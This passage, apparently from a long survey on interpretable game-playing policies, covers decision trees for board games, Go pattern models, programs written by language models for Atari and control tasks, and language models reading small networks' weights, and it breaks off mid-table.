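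A different kind of question could separate the two short programs. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, which requires each input, constant and intermediate calculation to have an intuitive explanation. People in its survey therefore had to find a formula's output and also judge how the formula behaves as one variable changes. For Pong, one could ask whether the action changes if an approaching ball and the paddle both move 20 pixels down. It doesn't change in the first program, because only their relative position matters, but in the second it depends on whether the ball crosses 108.5, which a reader has to look up.

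Many real programs fall between these extremes. One rule in *Scheduling That Speaks* adds up five named quantities, with weights such as 0.79 and −1.84, and applies a particular scheduling method if the total is above zero. The signs of the weights show that the method is more likely when many operations are available and less likely when processing times vary widely, but the exact weights are as hard to interpret as any threshold. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* acknowledges that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one. Counting leaves would then rank the two trees in the wrong order.

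## Board games: decision trees for Go, Hex and 41 other games

An Atari program chooses among at most 18 joystick actions, so each leaf of its tree can name one. A Go player chooses among as many as 361 points. A tree that could recommend any of them would need at least 361 leaves and 360 tests, nearly as many as VIPER's tree for Pong, even without considering which moves suit which positions. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) have thousands of possible moves. Legal moves also change from turn to turn, so a leaf in a Go tree might name a point that already holds a stone.

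Such a tree would also repeat itself. A Go player understands "capture the stone that has one empty neighbour left" as a single idea, but a tree that tests fixed points and outputs fixed moves needs a separate branch for every place on the board where such a capture can occur.

*Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by changing the tree's input. Each tree takes a position and one legal move, and evaluates that move. The program runs the tree once for each legal move, about 250 times in a typical Go position, and uses the results to choose a move. The tree can stay small on a large board because no leaf has to specify a point.

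### Patterns as inputs

The tests in these trees check for patterns of pieces around the move. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) defines a pattern as a set of conditions on cells near a reference point, usually the point where the move places a piece. A condition can require a cell to be empty, to hold a friendly or enemy piece, to hold a particular type of piece or to lie off the board. It can also require a cell to be closer than the reference point to a region that matters in the game, such as the edge a player has to reach.

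A pattern specifies each cell by a walk from the reference point, with turns given as fractions of a full circle. On a square grid, a step forward, a quarter turn right and another step lead to a diagonal neighbour. On hexagonal cells, turns are multiples of one sixth, and the software rounds other fractions to the nearest multiple. A pattern applies at every location and in every rotation and reflection, so one Go pattern can cover up to 2,888 placements (361 points in eight orientations).

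Each test checks whether a pattern matches, so none has a numeric threshold. The tree-building algorithm therefore doesn't choose cut points, which are the source of numbers like the 83.5 in Pong. The only numbers in the trees are in the leaves.

### How larger patterns grow from smaller ones

Listing every possible pattern in advance is impractical. In chess, each cell of a 3-by-3 area can be empty, off the board or occupied by one of 12 types of piece, which gives about 20 billion combinations. *Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games* (Soemers, Piette and Browne, 2019) instead starts with "atomic" patterns. Each adds only one condition, at most two steps from the reference point, to what the rules already require. The program adds larger patterns while it plays against itself.

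During self-play, a Monte-Carlo tree search picks the moves, and a simple policy learns to imitate it. The policy scores each legal move by adding up the weights of the patterns that the move matches, then converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The policy's error on a move is the difference between its probability for that move and the search's.

These errors show where a new pattern would help. The algorithm considers pairs of existing patterns that match the same move, and scores each pair as

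score = |correlation with the errors| × (1 − |correlation with its parts|)

The second correlation measures how closely the pair's matches coincide with those of the more similar of its two parts. A pair with a correlation of 0.30 with the errors and 0.95 with one of its parts scores 0.015, because it adds almost nothing to that part. Another pair with correlations of 0.20 and 0.40 scores 0.12, so the algorithm prefers it and merges its two patterns into one. Such a merger can turn "a white stone on one side" and "a white stone on the other side" into "between two white stones", and a further merger can produce a pattern for moves that complete or break a line of four.

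The full policies in the 2022 study start with 72 to 452 patterns, depending on the game, and training adds up to 400 more. Training takes only one or two hundred games of self-play, compared with millions for a typical deep network. This matters to the researchers because they work with Ludii, a software system with over a thousand games.

### Three kinds of redundancy

A list of patterns and weights is explicit, but the weights are misleading when patterns overlap. Suppose a large pattern has a weight of −0.5 and the two smaller patterns it came from have weights of +1 each. A move that matches the large pattern also matches both smaller ones, so its total is +1.5. A reader who saw only the −0.5 would conclude that the policy is less likely to play such moves, when it is more likely to play them.

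Soemers and colleagues distinguish three sources of overlap. Some overlap follows from logic and holds in every game. For example, a move next to a friendly piece is always next to a non-empty cell.

A game's rules create further overlaps between patterns. In chess, a pawn moves diagonally only to capture, so "a pawn moves diagonally" and "a pawn moves diagonally onto an enemy piece" match the same moves, apart from the rare en passant capture. In Breakthrough, the two patterns differ because pawns may also move diagonally to empty squares. Even in chess, people would probably prefer the second pattern because it shows the captured piece.

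Overlaps can also come from the players' habits. Search-based players nearly always open Tic-Tac-Toe in the centre, so the training games include few corner openings, and patterns that would differ after a corner opening look almost equivalent. Pong has the same kind of overlap because the opponent's paddle follows the ball.

Software can detect the logical overlaps without knowing the game, and Ludii already uses them to save time when it matches patterns. Detecting the other two kinds requires knowledge of the rules or of the players. A decision tree removes much of the redundancy, because once it has tested one pattern, testing an equivalent one doesn't split the data any further. But which of the two it tests may be arbitrary.

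### What the leaves contain

Soemers and colleagues compared several kinds of output. The closest to the original policy is a tree in which each leaf holds a raw score, the average of the policy's scores for the training moves that reach that leaf. How much more likely one move is than another depends only on the difference between their scores, so a move with a score of 3 is about 20 times as likely as a move with a score of 0.

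A second type of tree estimates whether a move belongs to the best quarter of the legal moves, the worst quarter or the half in between. A beginner can follow advice such as "probably in the top quarter", but the label does not distinguish an outstanding move from a fairly good one. A leaf can also give a move a 50 per cent chance of being in the top quarter and a 50 per cent chance of being in the bottom quarter, which does not help a player choose.

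The third type gives a single number between 0 and 1, which one can read roughly as the chance that the move is the best available. Its training target is

policy's probability for the move / policy's highest probability in that position

If the policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.02, their targets are 1, 0.95 and 0.05. Marking only the top move as correct would treat the second as no better than the third. Using the raw probabilities as targets would also be misleading, because the best of 250 moves may have a lower probability than a poor move in a position with only three moves.

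The simplest type uses the same target but forces the tree into a chain, or rule list. A made-up chain for Tic-Tac-Toe could look like this:

```
if the move completes a line of three:        0.95
elif it blocks a line of the opponent's:      0.80
elif it takes the centre:                     0.40
else:                                         0.10
```

A reader can forget each test after it fails. A chain of depth 5 contains at most five patterns, while an ordinary tree of the same depth can contain 31.

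### Playing strength in 43 games

The experiments covered 13 games with at most 11 playable positions, such as Tic-Tac-Toe, and 30 mostly larger games, including chess, Go, Hex and Reversi. The researchers built trees with maximum depths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10. In every game, each player faced every other player 50 times. The players included the full policies and one that moved at random.

On average, strength fell as the outputs became simpler. Raw-score trees were strongest, followed by the three-class trees, the best-move trees and the chains, though the differences between the first three were usually small. The raw-score trees were nearly as strong as the full policies.

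The teacher's training objective could matter more than the size of the tree. Half of the teachers learned to copy how often the search had tried each move, including moves it tried only to explore. The other half learned with an objective that concentrates the weight on fewer patterns and is less influenced by exploration. In the larger games, some single-test trees built from the second group of teachers played about as well as depth-10 trees built from the first.

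Soemers and colleagues then used the trees to guide a Monte-Carlo tree search and played it against an unguided search in the 30 larger games. Both sides had one second per move, and each pairing played 150 matches per game.

| Guide for the search | Median win rate | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 69% | 58% |
| Raw-score tree, depth 3 | 69% | 70% |
| Raw-score tree, depth 4 | 70% | 69% |
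| Raw-score tree, depth 10 | 67% | 59% |
| Three-class tree, depth 3 | 73% | 67% |
| Three-class tree, depth 4 | 72% | 68% |
| Three-class tree, depth 10 | 63% | 56% |

Trees of depth 3 or 4 generally did better than the full policy. The medians are close but the means are further apart, which suggests that the full policy fell behind mainly because it did very badly in some games. The trees probably did better because matching the full policy's hundreds of patterns takes time that the search could use to explore more continuations. A small tree can therefore win more often even if it evaluates individual moves less well.

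The study measured how strongly the trees played, but not how often they agreed with their teacher. It also did not test the trees on human readers, and the researchers describe the interpretability gains as hypothesised.

### Reading the trees for Hex

Soemers and colleagues examined the trees for Tic-Tac-Toe and Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. A basic tactic is the bridge, two stones of the same colour that do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent plays on one of these cells, the owner connects the stones by playing on the other.

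The best-move tree starts with a pattern related to this tactic, which matches moves that get between two enemy stones before they can connect. The tree gives these moves a 0.22 chance of being the best, compared with 0.01 for all others. The researchers describe the pattern as a less urgent, longer-range version of intruding on a bridge. It also appears lower down in the other types of tree.

The three-class tree starts with a pattern that matches every move except those along the opponent's edges. About 98 per cent of matching moves and 93 per cent of the rest fall in the middle class, so a player would learn very little from this pattern.

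The first pattern in the raw-score tree matches any move in the second ring of cells from the edge of the board. The tree scores these moves 4.16 and all others 25.86, so it almost never plays in that ring if another move is available. Soemers and colleagues know of no strategic reason for this and suspect that it reflects the limited skill of the players in the training games.

In Hex, the type of tree that generally played best had the least meaningful first test. The training targets may explain this. A raw-score tree is trained to reproduce the differences between bad moves as accurately as those between good ones, and most legal moves in Hex are bad. The best-move target puts all the bad moves near 0, so the first split is more likely to pick out good ones. This explanation is plausible but tentative, since it rests on only one game and the first test of each tree.

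Patterns in the Tic-Tac-Toe trees can also have unnecessary detail. In one tree, the pattern for blocking a line of two enemy pieces also requires a certain cell to be off the board, which is always true when the other conditions hold. Another tree's pattern requires a cell with empty cells at two opposite diagonals. Only the centre can satisfy this, so the pattern nearly amounts to "play in the centre". Like the extra digits in a threshold, these conditions hardly affect play, but a reader has to work that out.

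Although Go was one of the 30 larger games, the researchers did not interpret its trees. The trees' teachers were weighted sums of local patterns rather than deep networks, so the trees shortened policies that were already explicit. The results do not show that the method could do the same for a network like AlphaGo's.

### Go patterns before and after deep networks

Go programmers had used patterns long before this, but mostly took them from human games. Stern, Herbrich and Graepel (2006), in *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go*, collected 12 million exact arrangements of stones from 181,000 professional games. For each legal move, their program finds the largest stored arrangement that matches the stones around that point and looks up that arrangement's value. The program ranked the professional's move first in 34 per cent of test positions and in the top 20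 in 86 per cent.

Nobody could read 12 million patterns, and the largest ones mostly record particular openings. *On Move Pattern Trends* (2012) describes a trade-off in which very general patterns carry little information and very specific ones seldom recur.

Coulom (2007), in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, achieved a similar prediction rate, 34.9 per cent on a different set of games, with 16,780 shapes and a short list of tactical features. A move's strength is the product of its features' strengths, and its probability is that strength divided by the total strength of all legal moves.

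Many of these numbers make sense to a Go player. Putting one's own stones in atari, at risk of immediate capture, has a strength of 0.06. Extending a group that the opponent has just put in atari has a strength of 11.37, but this falls to 0.70 if the group is caught in a ladder. In a ladder, the attacker puts the group in atari after every extension, and the stones zigzag across the board until the group is captured or reaches a friendly stone that saves it.

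The features are readable because Coulom supplied concepts such as atari and the ladder, rather than leaving the program to discover them. A separate calculation determined whether a ladder worked. Even so, Coulom reports that always playing the most probable move gives a "terribly weak" player, which makes good-looking moves and huge blunders. The patterns were much more useful for guiding search. On the full-sized board, Coulom's program Crazy Stone won none of its 192 games against GNU Go, a leading conventional program, when it searched without the patterns. It won 37.5 per cent when they guided both its random playouts and its choice of moves to explore.

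Deep networks then predicted human moves far better. AlphaGo's first policy network, which Silver and colleagues trained on 30 million positions, predicted 57.0 per cent of human moves correctly, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result. AlphaGo still chose moves in its fast playouts with a weighted sum of small patterns, because the network was too slow.

### Rules from a strong Go network

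Perhaps the closest anyone has come to extracting rules from a strong Go network is the work of Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*. They studied KataGo's value network, which estimates who will win and does not choose moves. They removed stones from a position in every possible combination and recorded how the estimate changed. For two stones, the joint effect is

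effect = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is White's advantage, measured as the logarithm of the odds of winning. If v is 0 with neither stone, 0.2 with the first, 0.3 with the second and 1.5 with both, the joint effect is 1.0. It represents an AND rule, since it applies only when both stones are present. Zhou and colleagues extended the method to larger sets of stones and to OR rules, which apply when at least one stone in the set is present.

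The number of combinations doubles with each additional stone, so the analysis covered only ten stones at a time and left the rest of the board fixed. Ten stones allow 2,046 AND and OR rules. About 100 to 250 of these had a substantial effect, and they closely reproduced the network's estimates for all 1,024 combinations. Enough rules of this kind can reproduce any set of estimates exactly, so the important result is that a fraction of the 2,046 was enough for a close match.

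That is still a long list for one position, so the researchers looked for groups of stones that appeared in many rules and discussed 50 of them with professional players. Some made sense, such as a stone that added little because a nearby shape already served the same purpose. Others confused the professionals. In one position, a group of three stones favoured White by 1.00, while another group that shared two of those stones favoured Black by 1.15. The difference may reflect knowledge that people lack, or it may result from removing stones, which creates boards unlike those the network was trained on. Either way, each list of rules explains only one position.

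On a small board, rules can predict the winner about as accurately as a neural network. Giri, Granmo and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-based AI for Interpretable Board Game Winner Prediction with Tsetlin Machine*, trained a model to predict the winner of Hex positions on a 6-by-6 board, but not to choose moves. It was right 92.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.7 per cent for their neural network and 87.1 per cent for a decision tree. Each rule is a simple list of cells where a piece must or must not be, but each prediction is a vote among 10,000 rules, even though the board has only 36 cells.

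### Why Go resists short rules

No published program extracted from a strong Go network appears to play anywhere near as well as the network does without search. Part of the difficulty is that basic facts about a Go position do not fit into patterns of fixed size. For example, a group is in atari if it has only one liberty, which is an empty point next to any of its stones. A pattern of four neighbouring points is enough to check this for a single stone. But five connected stones can form 12 different shapes and six can form 35, even if rotations and mirror images count as the same, and each shape needs its own patterns.

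Ladders also depend on distant stones. A single stone near the opposite corner can decide whether a group escapes, so two positions can look identical around the move but require opposite decisions. Researchers have looked for such concepts inside Go networks, as in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), but finding a concept does not provide a rule for choosing moves.

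A person reads a ladder by imagining the moves one after another, and a short program can do the same. This simplified version starts with the group in atari and the defender to move, and ignores the possibility that the defender captures some of the attacker's stones:

```
function is_captured(board):
    extend the group at its last liberty
    if it has at most 1 liberty:  return true
    if it has 3 or more:          return false
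    for each of its 2 liberties:
        if is_captured(board after the attacker plays there):
            return true
    return false
```

The function calls itself until the group escapes or runs out of liberties, so the same few lines handle a ladder of any length. A decision tree cannot repeat a step, so it would need separate branches for ladders of different lengths.

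## Programs in richer languages, from template search to code written by language models

A general programming language adds arithmetic, memory, loops and functions to the tests and branches of a decision tree. In principle, a single line of arithmetic could replace a long series of threshold tests, and a short function can replace a separate branch for every length of Go ladder. Researchers have tried this with small languages built for one task and, more recently, with ordinary Python written by language models. The programs are far shorter than most extracted trees, but their constants often have no obvious meaning, and many of the programs do not describe any existing network.

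### A racing driver built from a template

Verma and colleagues called their 2018 framework PIRL, short for programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning. Its domain-specific programming language contains only what a certain kind of task needs. It has constants, basic operators, a `peek` instruction that reads a sensor at a chosen moment in the past, and a `fold` instruction that combines a series of readings, for example by adding them up.

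Even a language this small allows far too many programs to search, so the researcher also supplies a template, which Verma and colleagues call a sketch. They tested the method on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their template allowed if-then-else branches that lead to PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering for keeping a quantity at a target. A PID controller adds up three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the speed at which the reading is changing. The template left the choice of sensors, the conditions and all the constants to the search, which works as follows:

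1. A neural network learns to drive by reinforcement learning. It then drives one lap while the software records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. The search lists program structures that fit the template, shortest first, and fits the constants in each so that its output comes close to the network's actions. It lets the closest programs drive and starts from the one that earns the most reward.
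3. The current program drives a lap. The network labels each moment with the action it would have taken, as in DAgger, and these examples join the earlier ones.
4. The search removes parts of the current program and regrows them according to the template, which produces a set of similar structures. It fits their constants and keeps the program with the smallest total distance from the network's actions.
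5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reward stops improving.

The constants come from Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results of earlier trials to predict which values are worth trying next.

Verma and colleagues print the program that controls acceleration on Aalborg, the harder of their two training tracks. Rearranged so that the formula appears only once, it looks like this:

```
if -0.001 < track_pos < 0.001:  target = 0.44
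else:                           target = 0.40

accelerate =  3.97 * (target - rpm)
           +  0.01 * (sum of the last five errors)
           + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

The program's structure is easy to follow. It holds the engine at a target speed, slightly higher when the car is on the centre line. The constants are harder to explain. The position across the track runs from −1 to 1, so on a track 10 metres wide the car counts as centred only within a strip one centimetre across, and the higher target probably applies only for moments at a time. The weight of 48.79 on the last term can also make the program ease off while the engine is still too slow, which a reader would discover only by putting in numbers. For example, if the engine speed has just risen from 0.37 to 0.38 and the target is 0.40, the first term contributes 0.08 and the last −0.49.

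For the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, the search found an acceleration program with exactly the same structure. Both programs work by holding a target speed, but the weight on the summed errors is 5.02 for this track instead of 0.01, about 500 times larger.

Without the template, twelve hours of searching, the limit, produced no program that could finish a race. The search also failed when it used only states from the network's own laps. Without the network to guide it, the search found a slow program for the easier track and none for Aalborg.

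Although the network guided the search, the program describes the network's driving poorly. A lap of Aalborg took the network 1 minute 50 seconds and the program 2 minutes 39 seconds. The standard deviation of the program's steering was also only about a quarter of the network's. Verma and colleagues saw the smoother driving as an advantage, because they wanted the program that earned the most reward and used the network only to find it. But the program can't explain why the network steers so abruptly, because it doesn't steer that way itself.

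They also reported that the programs finished laps on four tracks not used in training, while the networks crashed on all of them. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly, not because they were programs. They halved the reward for forward speed and trained new networks. Of the 13 networks that learned the easier track, 76 per cent also finished one new track and 69 per cent the other. All four networks that learned Aalborg finished both of its test tracks. These results show that networks can transfer to new tracks too, although more than half of the training runs produced no network that could complete the track it was trained on.

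### When the vocabulary contains the concepts

The policy language in *DiPRL* is hardly richer than a decision tree. Its programs consist of actions and if-then-else branches whose tests are linear functions of the state, so they are oblique decision trees.

Memory lets a program describe behaviour that a tree cannot. Rajabpour and colleagues give an example, based on a 2020 system by Inala and colleagues, in which a car must leave a tight parking space. The policy switches between modes, moving the car forward and left, then back and right, repeatedly until it is clear of the car in front. A person would describe the manoeuvre in much the same way. But the switch from forward to back still depends on a threshold, happening when the car in front is at a distance of at most 0.30.

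Numbers disappear more completely when the language already has words for the relevant facts. In Karel, a teaching language for a simulated robot on a grid, a program can test `frontIsClear` or `markersPresent`, and the only numbers are the counts in its repeat loops. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, use Karel in one experiment and a vocabulary of chess facts in another. They illustrate the chess vocabulary with the fork, a move that attacks two enemy pieces at once:

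```
fork(Position, From, To) if
    make_move(From, To, Position, After)
    attacks(To, Square1, After)
    attacks(To, Square2, After)
    different_pos(Square1, Square2)
```

Like the Go patterns of Soemers and colleagues, the rule applies anywhere on the board. It is incomplete as chess advice because it also matches forks in which the opponent can capture the attacking piece, but a chess player can see what is missing and knows how to add it.

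However, the researchers wrote this rule themselves, from the chess literature. Their software learned others by searching for combinations of facts that match the moves beginners played but not other moves. It trained on 1,297 positions, each paired with the move played. On 100 further positions, the learned rules imitated the beginners better than random play did, using the chess engine Stockfish to measure how far apart the moves were. Random play is a weak baseline, and Krishnan and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether players understand the rules or improve by using them.

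The experiment also depends on the word `attacks`, which people defined in advance. A richer language makes a rule about attacks short, but the search does not discover the idea of an attack. Coulom's Go features were also readable because people had defined them in advance.

### Atari programs written by a language model

A language model can start with many more ideas because it has learned from a great deal of code and text. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write game-playing programs in ordinary Python. For Atari games, the program receives the positions, sizes and velocities of the objects on the screen and returns a joystick action. After each game, the language model receives the score and information about what happened, then revises the program. It gets 20 attempts, and the software keeps the best program. The language model used for the Atari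 games was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small by current standards.

In the general design, the language model writes a program's structure and a numerical search fits its constants to the reward. For the Atari programs, however, the language model also chose the constants, and its prompt stated that nothing else would fit them. The numerical search was used for simulated robots and for one experiment with Flappy Bird.

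In all six Atari games, the programs scored higher than PPO networks trained for 100,000 steps, and in most games the programs needed fewer than 60,000. With 20 million steps, PPO overtook them in Pong, Breakout and Freeway but remained behind in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. These scores are medians over three runs of the best single game in each run, so they reflect what the programs can achieve more than how they usually play. Revisions often made the programs worse. In 72 per cent of the 360 games played, the score was below the best that the same run had already reached.

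The final program for Pong scored 18 out of a possible 21. Without its comments and its checks for missing objects, it comes down to this:

```
predicted_ball_y = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy

if player.y < predicted_ball_y - 4:    move down
elif player.y > predicted_ball_y + 4:  move up
else:                                  stay still
```

Here `ball.dy` is the ball's vertical movement per time step. If the ball is at 70 and moving down by 3 pixels per step, the predicted height is 85. A paddle at 80 therefore moves down, although the ball is above it. The program has two tests and two constants, 5 and 4. Both constants have units and an apparent purpose, which is a clear improvement on the absolute thresholds in a typical extracted tree.

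Much of the improvement comes from choices that people made. The object list comes from OCAtari. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026), which also has language models write Atari programs, credits that representation with making the code more interpretable. The prompt in *Code to Control* recommends using relative positions over absolute coordinates, using a few clear cases over one elaborate expression, and acting on where things are going. The Pong program does all three. CART was run without this guidance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the language.

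### Separating structure from constants

Ahmed and colleagues tested this separation of rules from constants on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird falls under gravity, rises when the player flaps, and has to pass through gaps between pipes. They took three finished programs and changed the game's physics in eight ways. All three programs survived the full 20,000 steps under stronger gravity, added drag or narrower gaps without any adjustment. In five cases where a program failed, refitting only the constants restored full survival in three and helped in the other two. Refitting could not make a program work under reversed gravity, which would have required different rules.

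In programs like these, the structure contains the general strategy and the constants adapt it to a particular version of the game. A reader who wants to understand the strategy can mostly ignore whether a margin is 30 or 35 pixels, but can seldom ignore such details in a tree that spreads the strategy over dozens of thresholds.

Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, compared successive versions of programs that language models had written and revised for 27 control tasks, including Pong. Changing only the constants improved the best score in 34.6 per cent of attempts, and changing the structure did so in 33.1 per cent. But the median successful change to the structure supplied 9.3 per cent of a run's total improvement, compared with 1.4 per cent for the constants. A change counted as structural even if it also altered constants, so the difference partly reflects larger edits.

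The separation is much less helpful for the simulated robots in *Code to Control*. For half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, the language model defined 14 named quantities, such as body height, forward velocity and a periodic "gait clock". The numerical search then gave each quantity a weight for each of the six motors, 84 in all. The resulting controller ran 212 metres in 1,000 steps. The Python code lists the quantities the controller can use, but how the robot runs depends on the weights, which the printed program omits. Ahmed and colleagues had to examine the weights to find that the controller relies mostly on the body's current state and much less on the periodic terms, because the readable code would be the same if the reverse were true.

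### Readable names can mislead

The names and comments in a program can be wrong about what it does. One comment in the Pong program describes predicting the ball's position about 10 time steps ahead, but the code uses 5. According to another, the paddle holds the centre when there is no ball, but the code leaves the paddle where it is. Neither mistake affects play, but a person who read only the comments would describe the program incorrectly.

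The Flappy Bird program contains a more serious example. When the next pipe is far away, its rules amount to:

```
if bird_y > gap_centre + 50:  flap
elif bird_dy > 0.5:           do nothing
else:                         do nothing
```

The test on `bird_dy`, the bird's vertical speed, has no effect because both outcomes are the same, although it looks like part of a rule for timing each flap. Two more speed tests, with thresholds of 3.0 and 1.5, are redundant in the same way. The only speed test that can change the program's action applies near the top of the screen, so the program flaps almost entirely according to height, although a reader might infer from its variables that it balances height against speed. Software could detect these redundant tests, just as it can merge two leaves of a tree that have the same action.

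Even an accurate variable name may not explain why the code works. `predicted_ball_y` does hold a prediction, which, according to the comments, makes up for the paddle's delayed reaction. The previous version aimed at the ball's current position and scored −8. The revision that added the prediction raised the score to 18, but it also reduced the tolerance around the target from 8 pixels to 4. Ahmed and colleagues do not report testing each change alone, which would show how much each contributes.

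The prediction may help the program aim, either in addition to correcting for delay or instead of it. The program looks five steps ahead even when the ball is about to touch the paddle. If the ball is moving down by 2 pixels per step, the program tries to keep the centre of the paddle between 6 and 14 pixels below it, so the ball meets the paddle towards its edge, where the winning shots come from. The word "predicted" fits both explanations, but removing the prediction just before contact and replaying the games would help to tell them apart.

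Names can also influence how readers interpret a program before they examine its logic. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tests language models on code with confusing or placeholder names and finds that their understanding is sensitive to the choice of names. It also cites earlier evidence that misleading cues can cause human programmers to misinterpret code at first. This is a problem for readability scores that rely on a language model to explain a program, since the model may describe what the names suggest rather than what the code does.

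Reading a program's code settles some questions without replaying any games. The Pong program never refers to the opponent's paddle, so it cannot have the flaw that Delfosse and colleagues found in their agents, which followed the opponent instead of the ball. The code shows which inputs can affect the action and exactly how the action follows from them. It does not show why those actions score well, because that also depends on the game.

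In *EliteTable*, Farmer (2026) used language models to search for programs on six control tasks and chose the best by their performance on ten fixed episodes. On Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing above a line, the chosen programs improved during the search, but six of the ten final programs did worse than their first-round counterparts on 100 new episodes. The sample is too small to establish a general decline, but the result shows that a revision with a plausible explanation and a better score may suit only the episodes used to select it. Farmer also cautions that having a program's source code does not make it interpretable.

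### Replacing a network or explaining it

If a written program plays as well as a network, one can discard the network instead of explaining it. The essay *Learning Beyond Gradients* argues that hand-written rules fell out of favour largely because they took so much work to maintain, and that coding agents change this by reading failures, adding tests and revising the rules. Such a program can improve without anyone training a new network.

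The results support this view for many games. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written between attempts with a network that chooses actions during play. Both worked from the screen alone, without a supplied list of objects. Across 170 tasks in 34 browser games, the programs achieved an average of 47.8 per cent of the required progress, compared with 30.9 per cent for the network. The comparison favours the programs, because it takes the best of up to eight submissions and because a much larger model wrote them. When the same large model either wrote the program or played directly on 31 tasks, the programs' lead shrank to 32.3 against 26.5 per cent, and the uncertainty range included no difference.

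Replacing a network with a program is less attractive where no program plays as well, as in Go or, by the results above, in Breakout. It also doesn't help someone who has to explain decisions a network has already made. Ahmed and colleagues' language model had no access to a network's play. Its best Pong program, written on the seventh call, reflects the model's general knowledge, the advice in the prompt and feedback from its own earlier games. The program would be the same whether a Pong network followed the ball or the opponent. Zheng and colleagues call their method distillation, but their teacher is also a language model, so their programs also contain no information about a trained game-playing network.

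A rich language can explain an existing network if the search rewards agreement with it. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, worked with simulated animals that move around a grid and eat grass. Each animal's policy is a network with 300 weights, which evolved over many generations. The researchers trained a second network on 450,100 random formulas, so that it could look at examples of inputs and actions and write a formula that produces them. For one animal, it wrote:

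```
argmax(grass_left, grass_up, grass_right, age)
```

Argmax returns the position of the largest value, and the four positions stand for left, up, right and down. The animal goes left, up or right, whichever has the most grass, unless its age, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds all three amounts, in which case it goes down. The formula chose the same action as the network for 509 of 512 random inputs. A tree would need seven tests to find the largest of four values, even if each test could compare two of them directly.

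Nobody would recommend this rule, because it ignores the grass below the animal and makes older animals move down for no apparent reason. A programmer, or a language model asked for a good policy, would more likely write a rule that moves towards the most grass in any direction and stays put if the current cell has the most. That program would look better but describe this network poorly, since it would agree with the formula only about 58 per cent of the time, as calculated for independent random inputs.

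The example is small, and Wang and colleagues chose it from a preliminary experiment. The random inputs differ from those an animal encounters, so the three disagreements in 512 may understate or overstate how often the formula fails in practice. An Atari network is thousands of times larger, and the program that matches it most closely may not be short.

One could still try the same approach in Atari by giving a language model a network's recorded choices and ranking the programs it writes by how often they agree with those choices, instead of by game score. The recordings would have to include altered games such as LazyEnemy, because agreement in ordinary Pong cannot show which object, paddle or ball, the network follows. Otherwise a program could match the network's choices for different reasons, and its variable names would make the wrong explanation more convincing.

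## Language models that read and write policy weights

Most extraction methods collect a network's choices and fit a program to them. The network's weights can also be converted exactly, but the resulting tree is far too large to read. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) instead printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, what each network did. They also had Astra repair faulty networks and write new ones number by number, without a training algorithm. They call this weight-space programming.

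Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that some of their results rest on only three or four correct answers to toy problems. Later the same month, Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu trained new game-playing networks, ran most tests several times, and set the grading rules before the first call to Claude.

### A picture in the first layer

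The four networks in the original reading test played simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10-by-10 grid. Astra named all four games without a list to choose from. It was 99 per cent confident in its answer for the Breakout network, which had 17,253 weights.

Reading these networks is easier than that number suggests. Each input records whether a certain kind of object is in a certain cell, and the inputs have labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", as Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, observes. One can therefore calculate how large each input's weights are overall:

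size of an input = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

Here w₁ to w₃₂ are the weights connecting the input to the 32 neurons in the first layer. Goedecke computed this in three lines of Python and coloured each cell of the grid by the result. For Breakout, the large weights for the player lie in a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves. For Pac-Man, the large weights for moving objects follow the shape of the maze. A person could identify most of the games from these pictures, although Astra reached its answers without running any code.

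In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) showed the same four networks to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, three times each, and both named the right game every time. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the numbers within each layer, so the answers depended on the weights. The researchers then trained networks on three games of their own design. Astra recovered where objects appear on the board, but it mostly missed how the games work, including what each action does. It often named a familiar game whose rules did not fit.

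### Finding a byte and knowing what it holds

Kundu's Atari networks contained no such picture. Their inputs were the 128 bytes of the console's memory, each divided by 255, and their outputs were scores for the 18 joystick actions. Two layers of 64 neurons connected the inputs to the outputs, for a total of 13,586 weights. The networks for Breakout, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Freeway all had this shape, so the shape did not indicate which game a network played.

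Each line of the first layer's printout listed the 64 weights leading from one memory byte. Claude had no tools and no list of games, and the prompt allowed it to answer that the network was untrained.

| Network | Correct answers | Correct after reordering the neurons |
|---|---|---|
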